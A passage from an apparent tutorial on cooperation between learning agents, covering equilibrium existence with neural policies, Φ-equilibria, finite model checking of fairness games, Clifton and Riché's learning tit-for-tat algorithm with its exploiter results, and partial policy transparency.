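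A mixed strategy here is a lottery over entire networks. Each player draws a complete set of parameters before the game, and the chosen network may also randomise its actions. Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* that such a lottery may need infinitely many networks and is NP-hard to find, so no known method solves every case quickly.

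If each player has to commit to a single network, there may be no equilibrium. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) illustrates this with rock, paper, scissors, where at least one player always wants to switch if the players can use only pure strategies. Q-learning has this limitation, since it learns deterministic policies.

Even when players can randomise, an equilibrium may not exist. In one of the paper's examples, each player must use the same action probabilities in every state. The set of allowed policies is convex, meaning that any average of two allowed policies is also allowed. Convexity guarantees an equilibrium in a single-state game, but not in a Markov game. In the example, one player's best reply is always a pure strategy, and for every pair of pure strategies, at least one player would do better by switching.

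An equilibrium exists if each player can independently adjust its action probabilities in each state. Neural networks don't usually meet this condition, because the same parameters determine behaviour in many states. Training a network to forgive in one situation may make it more forgiving in others. Averaging the action probabilities of two networks may also produce a policy that no network of the same size can represent.

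Two special cases are relevant to fairness functions:

- If the full game has an equilibrium that the networks can represent, it remains an equilibrium when the players are limited to those networks. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so selfish networks that can represent it always have at least that one.
- If all players receive the same reward, an equilibrium exists for any compact set of policies. Two agents that each put a weight of 1 on the other's loss are in this position, because both are minimising the same total.

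An agent with a reciprocal weight has no such guarantee, since its weight changes with its partner's conduct.

### What training can find

Most guarantees in game theory require each player's payoff to be concave in its own strategy. The average of two strategies then earns at least the average of their payoffs, so a player that keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its payoff reaches its best reply. With neural policies, the payoff usually has many local maxima, and the player may stop at one that is not its best reply.

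In a small example from Cai and colleagues, players 1 and 2 pick numbers x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and player 1 receives (x₁ − x₂)² from player 2. Player 1 gains by moving slightly away if the numbers are equal, and player 2 gains by moving slightly closer if they differ, so no pair of numbers is stable even against small changes.

A weaker kind of local equilibrium always exists, in which no player can improve its payoff by following its gradient. In this game, every pair of equal numbers between −1 and 1 qualifies. But player 1's gradient is zero there only because its payoff is zero, its lowest possible value. A gradient method that starts exactly at such a point would stay there. Even this weaker equilibrium is hard to compute in general.

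Training can also miss an equilibrium that does exist. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) tests this in linear-quadratic games, where the players steer a system with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Of the 1,000 games sampled at each of several settings, between 0% and 25% had an equilibrium that policy-gradient learning avoided, depending on the setting. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (2019) adds that learning in these games may never settle, even though every point where it could settle is an equilibrium.

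*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* proves that gradient learning can settle on policies that are not a Nash equilibrium, even when all agents have identical payoffs. A failure to cooperate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the incentives are wrong.

Cai and colleagues propose a more practical standard called a Φ-equilibrium. The designer lists changes that a player might make to its strategy. A probability distribution over combinations of strategies is a Φ-equilibrium if no player could raise its average payoff by making a change on the list. If the list is finite, players can get as close to a Φ-equilibrium as they like using an efficient learning method, and the number of rounds required grows slowly with the length of the list.

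For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the list might include always defecting, defecting every third round, and defecting only right after a punishment ends. The guarantee is useful against those tactics but doesn't cover any that the designer left out.

### Checking a finite model

A designer can also replace a complicated game with a small finite model and check it exhaustively. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this for psychological games, in which payoffs depend on players' expectations as well as their actions. Rabin's fairness equilibria are equilibria of such games. The tool extends PRISM-games, a program for verifying games with chance events.

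In one test, a proposer could choose an even split of 5 each or a greedy split of 9 and 1. When neither player cared about kindness, the equilibria with the highest total payoff included one in which the proposer made the greedy offer and the responder accepted it. As the responder's sensitivity to kindness increased, the proposer became less likely to make the greedy offer. When both players had a sensitivity of 1, the best equilibrium was the even split.

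Randomising can be essential in these games. In an ordinary game, if only one player has a choice, some pure strategy is always among the best outcomes. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a psychological game in which the active player is indifferent between two actions, but the other player's payoff depends on the probability p of the first action:

u = −(400/81)p² + (40/9)p.

This reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 0.45. The pure strategies give only 0 and about −0.49, so a designer who checked only those would miss the best equilibrium.

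The method has to examine every combination of the sets of actions that the players might use with positive probability. Two players with two actions each have 9 combinations in each state, and with ten actions each they have more than a million. The tool also covers only a fixed number of steps, and beliefs can concern only the actions in the current state. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore treat the ultimatum game as if both players moved at once, because otherwise the responder's payoff would depend on an earlier decision. The limit on beliefs is serious for reciprocity, since a grievance is a response to an earlier decision.

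Researchers could still use a model of this kind to check a simple rule for responding to defection before training a network to follow it. This check would not show whether the trained network follows the rule. There may be no small model that faithfully represents a network that takes a game's raw pixels as input.

### Learning tit-for-tat

A neural agent may continue to learn after deployment, so its current policy is a poor guide to what it will do later. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) therefore treats the learning algorithm as the strategy. It distinguishes the base game, which the agents play, from the learning game, in which the principals (the people or organisations deploying the agents) each choose a learning algorithm. Each principal receives the long-run average reward that its agent earns.

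A pair of algorithms (σ₁, σ₂) is a learning equilibrium if neither principal could do better by deploying a different one. For the first principal, this means that

V₁(σ₁′, σ₂) ≤ V₁(σ₁, σ₂)

for every alternative algorithm σ₁′, where V₁ is its average reward. This is a stronger requirement than having both agents learn their way to a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Even if they do so, one principal might have earned more by deploying an algorithm that led the other agent somewhere else.

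There are usually many learning equilibria, as in ordinary repeated games. To choose among them, Clifton and Riché have the principals agree on a welfare function, which scores how good each combination of payoffs is. Their experiments use the sum of the two payoffs. Other functions, such as the product that the Nash criterion maximises, are harder to use with standard reinforcement learning. A learner can add up both players' rewards step by step, but it can't build the product of their totals that way.

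Their algorithm, learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), defines a defection as a departure from learning to maximise the welfare function. It maintains four models:

- A cooperative network learns to maximise the sum of both players' rewards.
- A punishment network learns to minimise the partner's reward.
- A model of a cooperative partner estimates how the partner would act if it were also learning to maximise the sum.
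- A model of the partner's actual behaviour learns to predict its actions without assuming that it is cooperative.

In the common form, the cooperative network has a weight of 1 on the partner's payoff loss. The punishment network puts no weight on the agent's own payoff, so it is more hostile than any finite negative weight on the partner's payoff loss would make it. In the prisoner's dilemma this is ordinary defection, but in other games the agent might give up a great deal of its own payoff to reduce the partner's slightly.

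At the end of every 20-step episode, the agent compares the last two models by calculating the log-probability of each of the partner's recent actions under both. If the partner is cooperative, the first of the two should predict almost as well as the second. The agent also estimates how much the partner is exploring, or varying its actions randomly to try new ones, and allows for this.

The agent judges whether a difference between the models is real by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the same data and comparing the models on each one. It rejects the idea that its partner is cooperating if at least a share q of the samples favour the unrestricted model. It therefore needs strong evidence when q is 0.95 but very little when q is 0.55.

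After detecting a defection, the agent uses its punishment network for one episode. In Clifton and Riché's prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator gains 1 and each round of mutual defection loses 1, so 20 rounds of punishment cancel the gains from 20 defections. The agent also announces that it is punishing, so a partner using the same algorithm accepts the punishment without retaliating or counting it as evidence of defection, much as in contrite tit-for-tat. This depends on honest announcements, because a partner that falsely announced a punishment could defect without being recorded as a defector.

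### Results and the exploiter

Clifton and Riché tested L-TFT in the prisoner's dilemma and Coins, with ten runs of each match. Pairs of L-TFT agents learned to cooperate in both games. Against a selfish learner, L-TFT punished effectively but received low payoffs, and the selfish learner did not learn to cooperate in response.

An agent built to exploit the test keeps its own copy of it and predicts whether its next selfish action would trigger a punishment. If so, it cooperates; otherwise, it acts selfishly. Even when this exploiter had the exact value of q, matches with it converged to mutual cooperation, apparently because it came to predict punishment whenever it defected.

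But the exploiter could gain in the meantime. The researchers measured average payoffs over the first 4,000 steps of the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection gives −2. The table shows some of the results, with the L-TFT agent listed first in the left-hand column.

| | Against L-TFT, q = 0.55 | Against L-TFT, q = 0.95 | Against an exploiter expecting q = 0.95 |
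|---|---|---|---|
| **L-TFT, q = 0.55** | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.98, −1.38 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| **L-TFT, q = 0.95** | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

The cautious test does best when both agents are honest, because it raises fewer false alarms. However, an exploiter that expects this test can take advantage of it. If the first principal secretly uses the suspicious test instead, the exploiter's payoff falls to −1.81.

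In the equilibrium of the resulting learning game, both principals randomize between two choices. The first uses the cautious test 88% of the time and the suspicious one 12%. The second deploys an L-TFT agent with the suspicious test 88% of the time and the exploiter 12%. Their average payoffs are −1.23 and −1.08. The exact proportions are uncertain because the payoffs have standard errors of up to 0.1, and some of the payoff differences that determine the equilibrium are smaller than that. In longer matches, every combination reached mutual cooperation by the end.

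The test is also fragile in practice. An earlier draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that it needed a fair amount of tuning. When the partner took an unexpected but equally good route to a coin, the test treated the partner as a defector. The researchers kept the policies more random to reduce this problem. The later version treats actions of nearly equal value as equivalent, as approximate Markov tit-for-tat in effect does.

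### Partial transparency

Detection would be much easier if agents could inspect one another's policies. In their earlier draft, Clifton and Riché consider perfect policy monitoring, where players can verify whether each action came from the agreed learning algorithm. They prove that, under this assumption, a version of their method is a learning equilibrium and the agents approach a policy that maximizes welfare at least locally.

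The method divides time into long blocks, in each of which the agent first learns and then applies what it learned. If another player defects in one block, the agent punishes it in the next and then returns to cooperation. The proof requires the agents to learn reliably and the punishment to leave a defector worse off. It also requires the effects of past play to fade at a steady rate, so that no action does permanent damage of the kind overharvesting causes in Harvest. Clifton and Riché regard this condition as unrealistic for real-world agents.

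Partial transparency could bring much of the benefit. Suppose an auditor inspects the partner's policy in one round out of ten, chosen at random. A partner that has raised its defection rate from 5% to 10% would go undetected for about ten rounds on average and gain about 1 point in that time. An agent that saw only the partner's actions would need about 150 rounds to detect the change, during which the partner would gain 15 points.

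If the auditor inspected only a snapshot of the current policy, they would miss exploitation like that of DUOS, so they would need to check the learning algorithm as well. To verify individual actions of a randomised policy, they would also need the random numbers that the agent used.

The exploiter needs to know the cut-off q, so an agent that reveals its policy and learning algorithm is better off choosing q at random and keeping it private. Revealing policies also doesn't prevent false claims about payoffs. Clifton and Riché assume that each agent knows the other's true rewards. If a principal exaggerates how much it gains from an outcome, the agreed welfare function will favour that outcome, and its agent can take more than its share while following the agreed algorithm perfectly.
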